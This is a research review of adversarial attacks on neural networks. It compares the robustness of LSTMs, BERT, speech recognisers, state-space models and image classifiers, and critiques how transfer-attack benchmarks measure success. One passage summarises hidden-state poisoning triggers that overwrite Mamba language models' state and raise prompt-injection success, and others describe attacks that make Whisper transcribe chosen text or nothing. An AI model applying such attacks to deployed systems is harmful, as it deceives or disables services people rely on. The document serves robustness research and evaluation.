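| Dataset | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT | Changed: convolutional | Changed: LSTM | Changed: BERT |
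|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 78.0% to 2.8% | 80.7% to 3.1% | 86.0% to 11.5% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 89.2% to 0.0% | 89.8% to 0.3% | 90.9% to 13.6% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.8% to 1.1% | 96.0% to 2.1% | 97.0% to 6.6% | 8.3% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| News topics | 91.5% to 1.5% | 91.3% to 3.8% | 94.2% to 12.5% | 15.2% | 18.6% | 22.0% |
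| Fake news | 96.7% to 15.9% | 94.0% to 16.4% | 97.8% to 19.3% | 11.0% | 10.1% | 11.7% |

The LSTM and the convolutional network are almost equally easy to fool, so recurrence on its own seems to make little difference. BERT keeps 3 to 13 percentage points more accuracy under attack than the LSTM. All three networks do relatively well on fake news, but more because of the task than because of the networks. Jin and colleagues found it easy to turn a real article into one that the classifier labels fake, and much harder to do the reverse.

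BERT's advantage disappears on another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, BERT's accuracy fell to 4.0% under attack, compared with 3.5% for InferSent and 5.1% for ESIM, which both use LSTMs.

The altered texts usually failed to fool other networks on IMDB but succeeded much more often on SNLI. When Jin and colleagues tested BERT on IMDB reviews altered to fool the LSTM, its accuracy was 87.9%, three points below its accuracy on clean reviews. The convolutional network's accuracy on the same reviews was lower, at 74.9%. On SNLI, accuracy on sentence pairs altered to fool another network was only 49% to 68%.

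Most of TextFooler's changes seem to preserve the label. Human judges gave the original and altered texts the same label 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for sentence pairs. Adding the altered texts to BERT's training data raised its accuracy under attack from 11.5% to only 18.7% on short film reviews. This defence was weaker than full adversarial training because the researchers built the altered texts only once.

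### Structure or pre-training

Unlike the LSTM, BERT uses self-attention instead of recurrence and is pre-trained. Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, separated the effects of these two differences by adding a BERT-style network that they trained from scratch. They attacked 100 Yelp reviews that all three networks had classified correctly, and in most of their attacks they searched for a single word whose replacement would change the prediction.

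| Attack | LSTM | BERT without pre-training | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1.1% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Synonyms from a list | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Word chosen by attention score | 62% | 35% | 17% |
| Greedy search, any replacement | 79% | 53% | 52% |
| Greedy search, similar sentence embedding | 78% | 53% | 50% |

(The synonym attack could change more than one word.)

Under the greedy attacks, nearly all of the gap appears between the LSTM and the attention network without pre-training, which suggests that structure explains most of it. When the attack replaces words with synonyms, pre-training accounts for almost half of the gap. This may be because a network learns during pre-training which words mean the same thing. That knowledge would help against synonyms but not against arbitrary replacements.

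These results warrant caution because they come from 100 reviews, so a difference of nine points is nine reviews. The network without pre-training also had only three attention layers, compared with BERT's 12, and lower clean accuracy (87.3% against 93.7%), so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

The greedy attack also often changed what the review said. Human raters gave the original label to only 52.1% of the altered reviews built for the LSTM, about the same as guessing, and to 68.8% of those built for BERT. If an attack counts as a success only when people still label the review correctly, the success rate falls from 78% to about 41% for the LSTM and from 50% to about 34% for BERT. This rough correction suggests that the real gap between the two models is much smaller than the table shows.

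Hsieh and colleagues found a similar ranking in translation. An attacker who could change up to three words made a chosen keyword appear in the output 27.5% of the time with an LSTM and 10.5% with a transformer. But they trained the LSTM themselves and downloaded the transformer, so the training was not matched. Overall, self-attention probably gives some protection that doesn't depend on pre-training, though the amount depends heavily on which replacements the attacker may use.

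### Speech recognition

A speech recogniser has to turn thousands of sound samples into a few dozen characters without being told when each character occurs. DeepSpeech does this by assigning a probability to every character, and to a blank, in each short frame of audio. A fixed rule then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks. With three frames, and "–" as the blank, five different outputs produce the word "no": nno, noo, –no, n–o and no–.

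The training loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probabilities of all these alignments:

L = −log Σ over alignments Π over frames p(character in that frame).

*Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) points out that this loss is fully differentiable, so an attacker can use it to push the output towards any phrase. The attacker doesn't have to decide when each character should occur, because the gradient gives most weight to the alignments that are already most likely.

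Carlini and Wagner used this loss in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) to attack Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which contains an LSTM. They minimised the CTC loss for a chosen phrase together with the size of the perturbation, and lowered the limit on its loudness each time the attack succeeded. The attack succeeded for every pair of recording and target phrase they tried. The average perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 2.8% of the recording's peak. The attack could make the network transcribe up to 50 characters per second of audio.

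Carlini and Wagner found that a single gradient step was not enough for these targeted attacks, because the adversarial recordings lay too far from the originals for a linear approximation of the network to hold. The attack required the network's weights, and the perturbation stopped working when they played the recording through a loudspeaker instead of feeding the file directly to the network.

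Later attacks on speech recognition often target transformers such as OpenAI's Whisper, which is unusually robust to ordinary background noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There Is More Than One Kind of Robustness*, showed that it is not similarly robust to adversarial noise. Perturbations 35 to 45 decibels below the speech severely damaged Whisper's transcripts or made it produce a sentence chosen by the attacker. These values are based on average power and Carlini and Wagner's on peaks, so comparing them doesn't show which network is easier to fool.

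Whisper also has a weakness that DeepSpeech lacks, because it generates its transcript one token at a time and stops when it predicts an end token. *Muting Whisper* (Raina et al., 2024) presented a 0.64-second sound that makes it predict that token immediately. When the sound was played before each recording, one Whisper model returned an empty transcript for more than 97% of recordings.

### Certified bounds

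Attacks can only show that a network fails at some distance from an input. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, computed a distance ε within which a recurrent classifier can't fail. Their method encloses each tanh or sigmoid between two straight lines over the range of its possible inputs. An LSTM also multiplies gates by states, so each product depends on two variables and needs a pair of planes instead. Working back from the last step to the first gives linear upper and lower bounds on each class's score. The classifier is provably safe at ε if the lower bound for the true class is above the upper bounds for all the others, and a binary search finds the largest such ε.

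Ko and colleagues tested networks that read an MNIST digit in 4, 7 or 14 slices. The table shows average maximum-norm distances for networks with 32 hidden units.

| Network | Steps | Provably safe up to | Attack succeeds at | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| Simple recurrent | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 19 |
| Simple recurrent | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 35 |
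| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The smallest perturbation that fools the network lies between the two distances. As the sequence grows from 4 steps to 14, the proven distance halves but the attack needs a slightly larger perturbation, so longer sequences don't seem to make these networks easier to fool. The proven distance shrinks because every step adds some slack to the lines and planes. The LSTMs and simple networks have similar values, which gives little reason to think that gates affect robustness on this task.

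According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), a later method called Cert-RNN gets tighter bounds by tracking the possible states with more flexible shapes, and it runs at least 19 times faster than POPQORN.

Ko and colleagues also computed bounds for one position at a time, on digits recorded as pen strokes. Later points in a stroke generally tolerated larger changes than earlier ones, the opposite of what one would expect from vanishing gradients. Their explanation is that each input records the pen's movement since the previous point, so changing an early movement shifts everything drawn after it. The method could also contribute, since the bound for an early point is computed through more steps and becomes looser.

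### A recurrent network in an engineering model

Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern of attacked positions in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*. They attacked four networks that predict pressure and flow in a heat exchanger from 102 inputs: the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature, and the heat flowing through the wall at 100 points. One of them, S-DeepONet, processes the 100 heat values in order with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. When the attacker could change three inputs, attacks on S-DeepONet concentrated on the last few heat values, which have the shortest path to the GRU's final state.

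All four networks were trained the same way and had errors between 1.3% and 1.5% on unaltered inputs. Roy and colleagues kept each changed input within one standard deviation of its average and counted an attack as successful if the prediction changed by more than 30%.

| Network | 1 input changed | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DeepONet (with GRU) | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% |
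| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% |
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% |

To explain the differences, they measured how strongly the whole prediction responds to each input i, called this sᵢ, and computed an effective number of sensitive inputs, (Σsᵢ)² / Σsᵢ². This number ranges from 1, when only one input matters, to 102, when all inputs matter equally. It was about 4 for S-DeepONet and 32 for NOMAD and MIMONet, so three inputs account for most of S-DeepONet's sensitivity. POD-DeepONet's value was 1, but the network can only output combinations of 32 fixed patterns, which limits how wrong its predictions can become. The networks differ in more than the GRU, so the experiment doesn't prove that recurrence caused S-DeepONet's weakness.

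These results came from an evolutionary search that uses no gradients. When the attacker could change three or more inputs, PGD succeeded against S-DeepONet 6% to 44% of the time, compared with 94% to 100% for the search. Testing with PGD alone would have greatly overstated the recurrent network's robustness.

Perturbations designed for S-DeepONet succeeded 83% of the time on that network but only 2% to 6% of the time on the others. Roy and colleagues conclude that the GRU's weaknesses are specific to its architecture, and that combining different architectures could be a good defence. The evidence for this is thin, partly because the attacks each changed one input, and 79% of the successful ones on S-DeepONet changed the inlet velocity or temperature, which aren't part of the sequence the GRU processes. Also, even one-input attacks designed for NOMAD and MIMONet succeeded only about 9% of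 the time, so transferred attacks were unlikely to succeed much more often.

### State-space models

State-space models have revived recurrence for long sequences. They drop the nonlinear function from the state update:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, and yₜ = Cₜhₜ.

Mamba, the best-known of these models, computes B, C and a step size Δ from the current input. The step size works much like a forget gate. A part of the state that decays by a factor of exp(−Δ) keeps 99% of its value when Δ is 0.01 and 0.7% when Δ is 5.

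An input that causes a large Δ can therefore erase much of what the model has stored. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) introduces short trigger texts that overwrite the hidden state in roughly this way, some optimised with access to the model's weights. Similar prefixes also made prompt injection more successful against Jamba-1.7-Mini, which combines state-space layers with attention. The paper describes the robustness of such language models as largely unexplored.

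Researchers have done more work on images. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) found that VMamba, an image classifier built from state-space layers, was more robust than transformers, but its advantage shrank as the models grew. The step size Δ gave some protection against white-box attacks. The survey *Mamba in Vision* (2024) reports that the parameters B and C were the weak points. Comparisons between ResNets and transformers changed considerably once researchers trained both the same way, and the comparison between VMamba and transformers could change too.

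Adversarial training seems to help these models less than others. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (2024) reports that pure state-space networks gained little from it, while versions with added attention reached a much better balance of clean and robust accuracy. The attention also made the networks overfit to the attacks used in training.

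## How the choice of victim changes an attack's measured success

Perturbations that fool one network often fail on another. Roy and colleagues found this with their recurrent network, and it is also true of image classifiers. To measure the effect, researchers use a surrogate network to create one set of perturbed images and test it on many victims, so any difference in success comes from the victims.

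Wang and colleagues did this in their February 2026 benchmark. They usually used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with 1,000 pictures like those of the 2017 competition, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The table gives success rates for four of their attacks:

- I-FGSM is PGD without the random start.
- PI-FGSM takes whatever exceeds the budget at one pixel and moves it to the surrounding pixels.
- VMI-FGSM adds momentum and corrects each gradient using the gradients at nearby points.
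- MEF looks for perturbations that keep working when the picture changes slightly.

| Victim | I-FGSM | PI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | MEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 99.6% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| VGG-16 | 36.5% | 74.9% | 70.8% | 95.3% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6% | 59.2% | 66.9% | 94.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7% | 57.9% | 57.3% | 91.4% |
| ViT | 7.5% | 16.3% | 31.9% | 68.4% |
| PiT (a transformer) | 11.7% | 16.9% | 47.0% | 80.8% |
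| Swin | 15.7% | 20.6% | 53.5% | 88.3% |
| Adversarially trained network | 39.7% | 42.1% | 41.9% | 47.6% |
| DiffPure (cleans the picture first) | 8.7% | 38.3% | 22.9% | 44.3% |

I-FGSM succeeds on 99.6% of the pictures against ResNet-50, 36.5% against VGG-16 and 7.5% against ViT. Its average over all 13 victims in the benchmark is 27.7%, or 21.7% without the surrogate, ResNet-50.

An attack's success on the surrogate is also a poor predictor of its success on other models. Single-step FGSM fools the ResNet-50 surrogate only 49.2% of the time, about half as often as I-FGSM, but it does better than I-FGSM against all 12 other victims. Wang and colleagues attribute this to I-FGSM overfitting to the surrogate.

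The adversarially trained network is probably not easier to fool than VGG-16, even though I-FGSM has a higher measured success rate against it. Wang and colleagues' formula counts every picture that the victim labels wrongly, including any that it would get wrong without an attack. The strongest attack in the table scores only eight points higher than the weakest against this network, so most of the 40% are likely to be ordinary mistakes. The results for targeted attacks support this, because a network rarely makes the one mistake the attacker wants by accident. All but one of the targeted attacks in the benchmark succeeded against this network at most 0.3% of the time, including one that succeeded against ViT 41.5% of the time.

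### Rankings that reverse

Which of two attacks succeeds more often frequently depends on the victim, so victims differ in more than how hard they are to fool overall. PI-FGSM has a higher success rate than VMI-FGSM on VGG-16 (74.9% to 70.8%) but a lower one on PiT (16.9% to 47.0%). The lead on VGG-16 is only 41 pictures, so another sample might remove it, but the gap on PiT is 301 pictures. PI-FGSM also leads against DiffPure.

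Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) found many such reversals when they tested 12 attacks on 18 victims in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*. The victims included convolutional networks, transformers, spiking networks, whose units send a pulse only when their accumulated input passes a threshold, and dynamic networks, which process a shrunken copy of the image first and then crops of the image if their confidence is still low. In the table, the surrogate is again a ResNet-50 and the budget is 16/255. LinBP computes the gradient as if the surrogate's ReLUs were always on, and the translation-invariant attack (TI) blurs the gradient.

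| Victim | PGD | Skip gradient method | LinBP | TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.86% | 85.40% | 91.50% | 31.16% |
| DenseNet-121 | 49.04% | 84.62% | 92.88% | 41.16% |
| Inception-v3 | 12.18% | 42.50% | 55.60% | 14.18% |
| ViT-S/16 | 3.82% | 21.58% | 15.16% | 6.32% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.34% | 13.40% | 9.50% | 3.56% |
| Swin-B | 2.86% | 14.58% | 11.30% | 1.74% |
| Spiking ResNet-34 | 35.26% | 59.74% | 79.74% | 49.08% |
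| Dynamic ResNet-50, 96-pixel crops | 7.65% | 19.20% | 17.51% | 23.68% |

LinBP beats the skip gradient method on the convolutional victims but loses to it on the transformers. LinBP leads by an average of nine points on the three convolutional victims. Adding all seven transformers that Yu and colleagues tested reverses the overall result, putting the skip gradient method ahead by 0.7 points.

The skip gradient method and LinBP have almost identical average success rates in the 2026 benchmark, 46.5% and 46.6%. The averages don't show that LinBP is 14.5 points ahead on VGG-16 and 10.8 points behind on PiT.

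TI is weaker than plain PGD on VGG-16 but is the strongest attack tested on the dynamic network. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the dynamic network first processes the image at a different scale from the one the attacker used to build the perturbation. TI's blurred perturbation should survive shrinking better than a fine one. But they reported results at the confidence threshold where most other attacks, but not TI, did worst, so part of TI's lead comes from that choice.

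### Why the order changes

The first-order formula for the loss shows how a reversal can happen. Let s be the surrogate's input gradient and v the victim's. With a single step, the attacker adds ε · sign(sᵢ) to each pixel value, and the victim's loss rises by about

ε Σᵢ sign(sᵢ) vᵢ = (2a − 1) · ε Σᵢ |vᵢ|.

Here a is the share of the victim's gradient, weighted by size, on which the two signs agree. If they agree everywhere, a is 1 and the transfer attack raises the loss as much as a direct one. If a is 0.5, the perturbation does not change the loss, and if a is 0.55, it raises the loss a tenth as much as a direct attack.

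The sum Σ|vᵢ| and the margin of the victim's answer depend only on the victim. A small sum or a wide margin makes every attack on that victim look weak, but doesn't change which attack is best. The agreement a varies with the combination of attack, surrogate and victim. So, as far as the first-order formula holds, two attacks can rank differently on two victims only if one attack's gradient agrees better with the first victim and the other's agrees better with the second.

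LinBP fits this account. VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 are built from convolutions and ReLUs, like the surrogate, so their gradients probably agree well with a gradient through the surrogate's linear parts. Transformers mix patches by attention and use smoother activation functions, so their gradients probably agree with it less. The skip gradient method gives more weight to short paths through the surrogate, and transformers also have skip connections, which may be why it does better on them. These benchmarks did not measure gradient agreement directly, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

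Networks in the same broad family can still have different gradients. Wang and colleagues also tested attacks built on a ViT. One, designed to confuse attention across different transformers, fooled VGG-16 87.0% of the time but Swin, also a transformer, only 8.4%. Another, which rescales the gradient in each layer and drops some patches, fooled VGG-16 79.7% of the time and Swin 81.6%. Su and colleagues had found similar differences among convolutional networks, where perturbations from VGGs transferred best.

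### TA-Bench and the choice of surrogate

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) varied the surrogate as well as the victim. Its benchmark, TA-Bench, covers more than 30 attacks and 25 networks. Ten of the networks serve as both surrogates and victims: five convolutional networks, four transformers, and MLP-Mixer, which applies dense layers to image patches. The tests used 5,000 ImageNet images that all ten classify correctly, a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 and 100 steps.

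Researchers who suspected that many attacks looked good only because they had been added to a weak basic method, such as I-FGSM, searched for the best combination of known improvements. The best combination adds noise to the picture, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes, pads and shifts the picture, and uses momentum. The momentum method is also called PI-FGSM, but it is unrelated to the patch-wise attack of the same name in the 2026 benchmark. Rescaling the brightness or mixing in other pictures as well made the combination slightly weaker.

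The table gives the average accuracy of the other nine networks for each surrogate, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| VGG-19 | 91.21% | 48.33% |
| Inception-v3 | 93.71% | 58.62% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.46% | 52.98% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.32% | 33.64% |
| ViT-B | 90.28% | 32.74% |
| DeiT-B | 90.28% | 36.58% |
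| BEiT-B | 89.56% | 33.72% |
| Swin-B | 94.81% | 45.24% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 94.37% | 46.60% |

ResNet-50 is the best surrogate for I-FGSM, and ViT-B is the best for the combined attack. Inception-v3, which was the usual ImageNet target for years, is the worst surrogate for the combined attack.

Li and colleagues recommend transformers as surrogates in general, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Each surrogate is left out of its own list of victims, so ViT-B, which is hard to fool, counts toward the average for ResNet-50 but not toward its own. They give the full list for these two surrogates with the skip gradient method added to the combined attack. Average victim accuracy is 28.8% for ViT-B and 32.0% for ResNet-50, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. On the eight victims that both lists share, the averages are 28.6% and 29.9%, and the gap shrinks to 1.3 points.

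The two surrogates also suit different victims. Adversarial examples made with ResNet-50 reduce VGG-19 to 2.7% accuracy and Swin-B to 47.7%, while those made with ViT-B reduce them to 28.3% and 23.3%. ResNet-50 is still the better surrogate if the attacker expects an older convolutional victim. ViT-B is safer if the attacker doesn't know what the victim will be, since none of the victims tested with it keeps more than 37.2% accuracy.

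Surrogates can also differ for reasons other than structure. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture, but Li and colleagues point out that they behave quite differently. With an attack that trains on the outputs of every transformer block, average victim accuracy was 35.9% when the surrogate was ViT-B, 24.7% when it was BEiT-B and 18.6% when it was DeiT-B. The 17-point gap between ViT-B and DeiT-B must come from training or from details such as input scaling. It is larger than the gap between ResNet-50 and VGG-19 in the table.

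The stronger basic method also changed the ranking of attacks. Li and colleagues tested NAA, which suppresses the most influential units in a middle layer. When they added it to I-FGSM, it had the best average over all ten surrogates, lowering victim accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65%. When they added it to the combined attack, victim accuracy was 42.60%, slightly worse for the attacker than the 42.42% without it. A similar method, FIA, made the combined attack much weaker.

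Other apparent advances came from extra computation. VMI-FGSM's correction, variance tuning, computes about 20 extra gradients at each step. Li and colleagues compared it with a simple attack that averages just as many gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and the simple attack was stronger. They got the same result for two other published methods. Wang and colleagues gave every untargeted attack ten steps, regardless of how many gradients each step needs, so part of VMI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM in their comparison probably comes from extra computation.

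### Adversarially trained surrogates

A surrogate's training matters most when it includes attacked images. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures and compared them as surrogates with public versions trained normally. For the main test, they built attacks on small versions of DenseNet, EfficientNet, MobileNet and ViT and applied them to larger networks from eight families. They used momentum integrated gradients (MIG), which averages gradients over copies of the image ranging from black to full brightness. The table gives the victims' average accuracy at a perturbation limit of 16/255.

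| Surrogate's training | Victims with adversarial training | Victims with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained surrogates gave stronger attacks on victims with and without adversarial training, and the advantage was much larger against those with it. Mądry and colleagues had also found in 2017 that an adversarially trained copy was a far better surrogate for their defended CIFAR-10 network than an ordinary copy. Awad and colleagues think that adversarially trained networks share more with one another because they rely more on the shapes of objects than on fine texture. Their maps of influential pixels in a few pictures suggest this but don't test it.

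To measure these accuracies, Awad and colleagues drew 2,000 pictures at random without checking that the victims classified them correctly. Most of their adversarially trained networks label only 57% to 69% of clean pictures correctly, so about a third of the pictures would count against such a victim before any attack. They also trained these networks with a budget of 2/255 but attacked them with 16/255. A direct PGD attack at 5/255 leaves most of these networks with less than 13% accuracy. The experiment therefore shows how attacks transfer between networks that have little resistance at the tested budget, and the pattern could differ at 2/255.

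The result also depends on the attack, as earlier figures from TA-Bench suggest. Li and colleagues compared several ways of training a ResNet-50 surrogate, again measured by the average accuracy of the victims:

| Surrogate | I-FGSM | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 87.79% | 35.70% |
| Adversarially trained (RFA) | 47.49% | 43.00% |
| Fine-tuned to push pictures away from natural ones (DRA) | 48.55% | 51.10% |
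| Several copies saved during fine-tuning (LGV) | 74.84% | 31.82% |
| Copies sampled from a distribution of weights (MoreBayesian) | 63.40% | 27.09% |

The adversarially trained surrogate is much better than the ordinary one with I-FGSM, but worse with the combined attack. Random changes to the picture and adversarial training probably both stop the attack from exploiting quirks of the surrogate, so an attacker who already uses one gains less from the other. This can greatly affect a ranking. When Wang and colleagues combined DRA with a simple momentum attack, it had the highest average of all attacks in its category in the 2026 benchmark, 86.4%, but on TA-Bench it was the worst of these surrogates once the attack was strong.

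Awad and colleagues found that defended victims had 13% accuracy under attacks from defended surrogates. TA-Bench's figures don't contradict this, because its main victims are ordinary public models. An attacker who knows that the victim had adversarial training has good reason to use a surrogate that had it too.

### Medical images and errors that were already there

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured how well attacks transfer between networks on four sets of medical images: tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. They ran seven attacks at five budgets on four convolutional networks and three transformers, transferring attacks only within each family. Attacks between different transformers succeeded 91.1% to 93.4% of the time for every pair. Among convolutional networks, Inception-v3 was the easiest victim (81.2% to 82.4%) and ResNet-50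 the hardest (72.0% to 73.5%).

Curl and colleagues conclude that an attacker with access to one transformer can reliably attack others, but this is doubtful because the perturbation budget had so little effect on their results. When they raised it from 2/255 to 32/255, success against convolutional victims rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%, and success against transformers stayed between 91.4% and 92.8%. They infer that success has little to do with the size of a perturbation. But they used networks pretrained on ImageNet without any further training on medical images, and counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success, including any the network would have given without it.

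A network that has never learned to recognise seven kinds of skin lesion will classify them at random and be wrong 86% of the time. Most of the measured success may be error that was present before the attack. This would also explain why six of the seven attacks, from single-step FGSM to VMI-FGSM, had transfer success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. If so, Curl and colleagues' matrices might mostly show which untrained classifiers had the highest error before the attack. Inception-v3 was the easiest convolutional victim here but the hardest for most attacks in the two ImageNet benchmarks, which fits this reading.

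### Different victims under one name

Two studies can rank attacks differently even when they nominally use the same surrogate, victim and attacks. Yu and colleagues found that plain momentum had a higher success rate than VMI-FGSM when transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 (61.96% against 56.88%). Wang and colleagues found the reverse (57.9% for momentum against 70.8% for VMI-FGSM). Both used a budget of 16/255, but they used different images, numbers of steps (40 and 10) and definitions of success, and perhaps different weights or code. Neither study varied these one at a time, so the results don't show which of them changed the order.

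The weights behind a model's name can change without notice. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a widely used software library, now supplies ResNets trained with stronger data augmentation, and that these are more robust than the old ones. The name "ResNet-50" alone could therefore refer to either version. "ViT" is even less specific because it covers models of different sizes. In Yu and colleagues' tests, PGD fooled ViT-S/16 3.82% of the time and ViT-L/16 1.02% of the time.

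A victim's preprocessing also affects an attack's measured success. A deployed ResNet-50 usually resizes a picture to 256 pixels a side and keeps the central 224-by-224 square, but many papers feed the attacked picture straight into the network. Li and colleagues attacked their victims both ways, using I-FGSM with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The victims' average accuracy was 86.16% without the usual preprocessing and 87.79% with it, so preprocessing removed about an eighth of the attack's successes. Saving the picture has a similar effect, since an ordinary image file rounds every pixel value. Wang and colleagues recommend saving attacked pictures before testing them, which many studies don't do.

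The scale of the pixel values can greatly affect an attack's measured success. Some networks rescale pixels from the range 0 to 255 to the range −1 to 1. Awad and colleagues note that a budget of 1 on the rescaled values is equivalent to 128 on the original ones. By the same arithmetic, a budget of 8/255 applied after this rescaling allows a change of only 4/255 of the brightness range. Awad and colleagues solved the problem by building the rescaling into every network.

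The perturbation budget is 8/255 on TA-Bench and 16/255 in the other two ImageNet benchmarks. A larger budget usually raises all success rates, but by different amounts. Yu and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks changed with the budget, and that one attack transferred better to convolutional networks at 16/255 than at 32/255.

### Three ways to count

The three ImageNet benchmarks also define success differently:

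| | Li and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 5,000 that all ten main networks classify correctly | 5,000 that all seven surrogates classify correctly | 1,000, with no such condition in the formula |
| Score | The victim's accuracy | Of the pictures that fool the surrogate, the share that also fool the victim | Share of all attacked pictures that the victim gets wrong |
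| Budget | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Steps | 100 | 40 | 10 |

Suppose a victim gets 200 of 1,000 pictures wrong before an attack and 440 wrong afterwards, including the same 200. The attack fools the surrogate on 900 pictures, and the victim gets 430 of those wrong. Wang and colleagues' formula gives a success rate of 44% (440 of 1,000), and Yu and colleagues' gives 48% (430 of 900). If only the 800 pictures that the victim originally classified correctly count, the rate is 30% (240 of 800), which Li and colleagues would report as 70% accuracy.

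Counting only pictures that fool the surrogate favours attacks that often fail on it. One example is the interaction-reduced attack, which penalises perturbations whose pixels work only in combination. In Yu and colleagues' results, 66.34% of the pictures that fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate under this attack also fooled VGG-16, compared with 61.96% under plain momentum. However, the interaction-reduced attack fooled the surrogate on only 92.84% of the pictures, while momentum did so on 99.98%. Of all 5,000 pictures, 61.6% fooled both networks under the interaction-reduced attack and 61.9% under momentum, so the lead disappears. These shares leave out any pictures that fooled VGG-16 but not the surrogate.

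Filtering out misclassified pictures removes ordinary mistakes only for the networks used in the filter. Yu and colleagues' spiking and dynamic networks were not among them, so the high success rates against spiking networks may include pictures those networks misclassify even without an attack. The same applies to the 15 extra victims on TA-Bench.

Yu and colleagues propose three scores for a group of victims. The first treats the averaged output of all 18 networks as a single victim, the second counts how many of the 18 each picture fools, and the third counts a picture only if it fools all of them. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the skip gradient method beats LinBP on the averaged network (21.62% against 13.44%) and on fooling all 18 (1.22% against 0.52%), but LinBP fools more networks per picture (8.29 against 7.74). LinBP's higher count comes from its success against convolutional and spiking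 networks, whereas fooling all 18 also requires fooling the transformers. The count would matter most to an attacker who sends one picture to an unknown system, while an attacker who needs the same picture to pass several different systems would look at how often it fools them all.

Li and colleagues instead report the average, best and worst results across all surrogates. The worst result is useful to an attacker with little choice of surrogate and exposes methods that work well on only one network.

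### Direct attacks

The ranking of white-box attacks, which need no surrogate, can also depend on the victim. PGD does almost as well as AutoAttack on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, but it can fail almost completely on a victim with masked gradients.

AttackBench, the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, deals with this by scoring each attack relative to the best result that any tested attack achieved on the same victim. An attack that leaves a well-defended network at 46% accuracy when the best leaves it at 44% gets a good score, even though its success rate is far lower than on an undefended network. AttackBench then averages these scores over victims for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, and very few attacks beat all their competitors. It also gives every attack the same limit on passes through the victim, so none can win through extra computation alone.

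A relative score depends on which attacks are compared. If all of them fail on a victim with masked gradients, the best of them still gets the maximum score. An average over victims also depends on which victims are included, so a ranking based on ordinary and adversarially trained image classifiers may not hold for a network with unusual gradients. For example, a gradient-free search did far better than PGD on the recurrent network of Roy and colleagues.

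### What a comparable test needs

Two success rates are comparable only if the pictures, the budget, the pixel scale and the victim's weights and preprocessing are the same. Researchers should save the attacked pictures as ordinary image files and count only those that every victim classified correctly before the attack. A paper should report accuracy on clean pictures and the result under attack for each victim separately, because an average across victims depends on which ones are included. Attacks should get the same number of gradient computations, not the same number of steps, and each should build on the strongest available basic method. Researchers should also use several surrogates from different families, because a single standard surrogate, such as the GCN in graph research, makes victims that differ from it look more robust.

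Testing an attack on more victims takes little extra computation. On TA-Bench, building one set of attacked pictures takes 5,000 × 100 = 500,000 forward and backward passes through the surrogate. Testing them on one more victim takes 5,000 forward passes, which is less than 1% as much work if the networks are of similar size. Adding a surrogate takes another 500,000 forward and backward passes for each attack. Attacks that average many gradients take even more computation. In tests by Awad and colleagues, for example, MIG took about seven times as long as 20-step PGD. Studies that test a new attack on only three or four victims therefore save very little computation by leaving out the rest.

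Testing on more pictures reduces the part of the difference in success rate between victims that is due to chance. At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about three percentage points with 1,000 pictures and 1.4 with 5,000. This margin covers only the variation that comes from the choice of pictures. To measure how much results vary between training runs, researchers would have to train each victim more than once.

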